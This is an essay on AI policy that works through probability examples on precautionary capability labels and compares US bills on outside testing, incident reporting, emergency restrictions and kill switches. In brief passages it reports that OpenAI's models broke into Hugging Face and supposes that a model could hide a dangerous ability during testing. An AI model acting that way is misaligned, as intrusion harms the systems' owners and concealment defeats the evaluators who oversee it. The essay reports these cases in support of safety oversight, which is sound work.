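Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the models a company tests have a certain dangerous capability. The company labels every model for which it can't rule out the capability, so it labels 95% of the models that have it but also 30% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, 95 of the 100 with the capability get the label, and so do 270 of the 900 without it. The probability that a labeled model has the capability is therefore 95 in 365, or about 26%.

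Suppose also that a model with the capability would do 100 units of harm if nobody acted, and that a measure would halve the harm. Then:

expected benefit = probability of the capability × harm × share of the harm prevented

0.26 × 100 × 0.5 = 13

A safeguard that costs 5 units is worth adopting, but a recall that costs 30 is not.

Outside experts then test the labeled models with their own methods. Their test flags 90% of the models that have the capability and 10% of those that don't, or about 86 of the 95 and 27 of the 270. A model flagged by both tests has about a 76% chance of having the capability. The expected benefit of halving the harm is now 38, which is enough to justify the recall.

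If the outside test clears a labeled model, the probability falls to about 4% and the expected benefit to about 2. Even the safeguard then costs more than its expected benefit, so outside testing can save a company money as well as prevent harm.

These calculations compare each measure with doing nothing, but a company that already has a safeguard should count only the additional harm that a recall would prevent. Suppose the safeguard prevents half the harm, and a recall would prevent all of it but cost 25 units more. The recall would then prevent another 13 units of expected harm at a probability of 26%, and another 38 at 76%, so it is still worthwhile only at the higher probability.

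The probability rises from 26% to 76% only if the outside test makes different mistakes from the company's. If the experts repeated the company's test, they would flag the same models and the probability would stay at 26%. Real outside checks are often somewhere in between. When university researchers verified Anthropic's ExploitBench results, they could catch scoring errors, but they relied on runs that Anthropic had carried out.

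### What changes the answer

The table changes only the share of tested models that have the capability. The benefits are for a measure that halves the harm.

| Share with the capability | Probability after the label | Expected benefit | Probability after both tests | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.5 | 22% | 11 |
| 10% | 26% | 13 | 76% | 38 |
| 50% | 76% | 38 | 97% | 48 |

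The label alone justifies the recall if half of all models have the capability, but doesn't justify even the 5-unit safeguard if the capability is rare. The share of models with the capability rises as models improve, so a company's "cannot rule out" deserves more weight for a leading hacking model in late 2026 than it would have two years earlier.

In the formula, harm means the harm the model adds to what people could already do. If free models offer 90% of the same help, the harm figure falls from 100 to 10. Halving it is then worth at most 5 units, even if tests have proved the capability. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly about this figure, since Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggested that the reported jailbreak added almost nothing.

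A restriction also prevents less harm if other developers soon catch up. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over two years, but an open-weight model will offer the same capability after six months. A recall can then prevent at most a quarter of the harm. At a probability of 76%, its benefit is at most 19 units, which no longer exceeds the cost of 30.

### Why past labels are a poor guide

Applying this method to a real model requires error rates, which can be hard to estimate from the record of past labels because a successful warning can look like a mistaken one. If organizations replace their encryption before anyone exploits the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, the warning may seem exaggerated because no harm followed.

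There are also very few cases. If someone reviews six well-known designations and judges three to be false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from about 12% to 88%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 designations, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

The best-known labels aren't a fair sample. If companies issued 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, and journalists wrote about all 20 wrong ones but only 10 of the correct ones, two-thirds of the labels people remembered would be false alarms. The bias can also run the other way, because people also remember a label that was followed by a break-in.

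Even with a large and fair sample, a single success rate for designations would mean very little, because the sample would mix different kinds of claims. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was speculative, Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was based on tests, and the Pentagon's label on Anthropic was about trust in a supplier.

Companies could make their precautionary labels easier to judge by attaching a probability to each, because saying only that they "cannot rule out" a capability is compatible with almost any outcome. If a company gave 20 models a 25% chance of having a capability, about five should turn out to have it. If none did, or 15 did, outsiders would know that the company's estimates were badly off.

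Better incident reporting would also help. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, so officials would learn about near misses. But the bill specifies little about what a report must contain and gives officials no power to demand documents.

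Aviation separates reporting from investigation. Pilots and other staff can report near misses confidentially, usually without punishment, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with subpoena power. The US government created a similar body for hacking in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it had no subpoena power and no law protecting its existence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. An AI investigator would probably need its own statute to last long enough to build a useful record.

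### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Flagging more models helps people deal with more dangerous ones only if they keep acting on the warnings. Suppose 100 models include ten with a dangerous capability. On average, a cautious company flags 9.5 of the ten and 27 of the others, while a stricter company flags eight of the ten and 4.5 of the others. If people act on 90% of the stricter company's warnings, they deal with 7.2 dangerous models. The cautious company does better only if people act on at least 76% of its warnings.

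The evidence from AI is indirect and mixed. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, commentators cited the seven-year-old warning about GPT-2 as a reason for doubt. But the US government still restricted Fable 5 two months later, based on one reported jailbreak. Forecasters also lowered their estimates of the risk of a disastrous outbreak only slightly after novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it.

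A visible incident may restore attention quickly. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, *Congress moves at tech pace* observed that the world had "far fewer skeptics this week than it had last week". Members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI on July 23, two days after the disclosure, though one had been in preparation for weeks. This is some reassurance that skepticism isn't permanent, but if people believe a warning only after an incident, the warning has failed to prevent that incident.

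Accurate warnings can wear people out too. The maintainers of curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month because they were receiving so many good ones. A higher standard of proof for designations would ease this burden, but only by reducing the number of warnings.

Lost credibility does more damage when a measure depends on other people's cooperation. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 worked the same way whether or not the public believed Anthropic's label. But thousands of organizations will patch their software or replace their encryption only if they take a warning seriously.

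Companies could protect the credibility of their strongest warnings by using different names for precautionary and confirmed designations. OpenAI labeled GPT-6 Astra "Critical" both before and after it had confirmed the capability. If further testing had cleared the model, many people would have concluded that "Critical" was an exaggeration, and might have discounted the next confirmed case.

### Outside testing and published criteria

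The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered frontier models and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

The Federation of American Scientists' remedy is to have federally funded research and development centers, which work mainly for the government, assess models. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services. The centers already have secure facilities and relevant staff, so the Federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

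This would provide something like the outside test in the worked example without exposing classified methods. The centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model gets the label. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them. That department includes the NSA and has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026. The proposal therefore protects better against technical mistakes than against political pressure.

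The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. This would make favoritism harder. The Center for American Progress warns that under the present secrecy, an administration could give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. But even with published partner criteria, the public wouldn't know which abilities earn a model the designation, and so couldn't count the NSA's false alarms and misses.

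Foreign governments are another source of independent tests. The UK's AISI has produced some of the best public evidence on models' hacking abilities. Conner says it is still unclear whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the United States could lose one of the few testers independent of both the developer and the NSA.

Congress is considering several ways to organize testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three leading bills in early December, when none had become law.

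| Bill | Who tests | Main power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private organizations with a government license | Temporary emergency orders, in the July version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The details given here come from the July version.

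Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, prefers private testers. He argues that licensed organizations would compete for business and attract talented engineers, and that they could lose their licenses for bad work. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

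This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because each developer would hire the organization that judges it. King expects developers to avoid testers known to be slow or incompetent, but they might also avoid testers known to be strict. The July bill partly addresses this by requiring an annual report to Congress on whether the testers remain independent of the industry.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading AI companies. A government team could therefore be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that has to start from nothing. But mandatory testing would achieve little unless the team had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major release.

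Without waiting for Congress, the White House's new AI task force gave leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own policy provides less information than one who tests the model. King makes the same distinction about the FRONTIER Act, which would require only a compliance audit for mid-sized developers but, for the largest, a judgment of whether their safeguards are adequate.

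Companies could also publish better criteria without waiting for a law. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best existing practices would score 54% on their scale, three times the median. They also want companies to publish their policy changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards.

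### Comparison with public tools

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. For weapons, the definition sets a baseline by requiring that the model provide help that is "not otherwise publicly available".

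Such a rule would have required the government to ask early on whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Weaker models are already on the market, so this comparison is probably the easiest improvement available to anyone who issues or acts on a label, provided the tasks are hard enough.

If the baseline is whatever is publicly available, however, two companies that release equally dangerous models at about the same time can each argue that their own model adds nothing because the other is available. Officials could respond by adding a fixed baseline of older tools, or by judging similar models together when several appear at once.

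King and the Canary Institute's commentary both criticize another part of the bill, its compute threshold. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. King would let officials move it in either direction, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated benchmarks. Either change would reduce the number of dangerous models that the bill fails to cover.

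### Expiry dates and appeals

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

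Weak evidence does not automatically justify a short order. If the earlier recall's 30-unit cost and 13-unit benefit are both spread evenly over a year, a 45-day recall costs 3.7 units but prevents only 1.6 units of harm, so it is still not worthwhile. A recall that short makes sense if the first weeks are unusually dangerous, for example because defenders haven't yet patched their software, or if the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

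An expiry date on a restriction is useful mainly because it makes officials look at the evidence again. Without one, a restriction can outlast its reasons simply because nobody has asked to remove it. The designation need not lapse with the restriction, because some capabilities stay dangerous even after they become common.

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a 45-day limit would not have ended them sooner. Anthropic would have gained more from a written finding and a hearing. The July bill provides for an expedited hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and then for review in the federal courts. It would also make this process the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still try to use export controls on other grounds, such as who has access to a model abroad.

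Trahan's summary gives no standard of proof for the hearing. Under the usual rule in civil cases, the Secretary would have to show that the danger was more likely than not to be real. If the question were whether a model had the capability, that rule would block the 5-unit safeguard at a probability of 26%, although the safeguard is worth adopting above 10%. It would also allow the 30-unit recall at 55%, although the recall is worth ordering only above 60%. A better rule would require stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions.

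The Center for American Progress also wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override restrictions, and would apply these checks whatever legal power the government uses. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to letting one person do this in secret. Appeals can take weeks, though, and a company that wins one may still have lost customers to a competitor.

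### Matching the response to the evidence

Several proposals would give officials options between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Throttling, or slowing a model down, might limit large automated attacks while leaving most customers with some service.

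The conditions under which officials could use the strongest option matter as much as whether they have milder ones. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems "deemed capable" of causing catastrophic harm. Capability alone is a poor reason for a shutdown, since a capable model may also have good safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra did, for example.

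Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies decide in advance what level of protection each level of risk requires, leave a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and commit to pausing if they can't provide the required protection. This would make it harder for executives to reinterpret an inconvenient result just before a launch.

A policy along these lines might work as follows:

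| Evidence | Proportionate response |
|---|---|
| The company cannot rule the capability out | Filters and monitoring that are easy to adjust, while outside testers examine the model |
| The company has demonstrated the capability | Restricted access, and early notice to the government |
| Outsiders confirm it, and weaker models cannot do the same | A delayed release or a temporary restriction |
| Outsiders also show that the safeguards fail | Withdrawal until the developer fixes them |

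Officials may sometimes have to skip steps, for instance if a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Even then, they could ask for a short delay to test the model.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act handles the earlier stages less well than emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the testers of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary. The Secretary would have no duty to act, and the bill provides no money for the new office that would run the system. Without skilled staff, a government will tend to do nothing until it panics, even if the law gives it many options.

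### The case for acting before proof

Older industries such as aviation became safer largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this may not work for AI, because some harms could be global or irreversible, and capabilities may grow faster than safeguards. A model might also hide a dangerous ability during testing. Officials who insist on proof could then wait indefinitely for evidence that the tests cannot provide.

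Proof can also arrive too late to be useful, as it did in the biology trial, where newer models came out before the results. Legislation can take even longer. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, about as long as the time between Anthropic's label on Claude Opus 4 and December 2026. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model would start almost immediately, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

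Political support for early action grew during 2026. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They cited that summer's incidents and argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) compared AI with social media, on which he thinks Congress waited too long to act. He later introduced the MONITOR Act.

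In the worked example, the case for precaution depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, the 30-unit recall is worthwhile at any probability above 6%, so the company's label alone justifies it. This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence for a model with dangerous biology capabilities, where the worst outcome is a pandemic, than for one that mainly helps people write phishing emails.

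### The case against

The same arithmetic shows how precaution can go wrong. If someone puts the harm at 10,000 units, the recall is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 0.6%. In the example, a model that passes the company's test still has a 0.8% chance of having the capability, so the company would have to recall every model, whether it passed or failed, and the test would make no difference. Anyone who relies on an enormous estimate of harm should therefore have to defend it as carefully as the label.

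A decision to restrict a model should also take into account the harm that the restriction can cause. The June export controls, for example, interrupted defensive work. Restrictions may also lead some users to switch to open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows for such harm in principle, because it treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But there is no agreed way to weigh the benefit of repaired software against a small chance of disaster.

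A power to act without proof is also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress warns that under a secret system, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Outsiders would struggle to tell favoritism from honest caution, because nobody would have demonstrated the danger in either case.

One alternative is to measure first and regulate afterwards. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would set up a secure federal testing program, is intended partly "to ensure that regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing". Better measurement would improve every number in the calculation. But postponing all safeguards until the program produced results would also be a decision, and in 2026 leading models changed substantially within a few months.

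These objections are much stronger against recalls and bans than against modest safeguards. A filter that blocks a few legitimate questions is easy to loosen when better evidence arrives, and it gives officials little opportunity to punish a company they dislike. Withdrawing a model from everyone is disruptive even if it lasts only a few weeks, so a government should normally have an independent test and a comparison with weaker models first. The main exception is publishing a model's weights. Nobody can undo that, so officials can reasonably ask for a month's delay based on a precautionary label alone.
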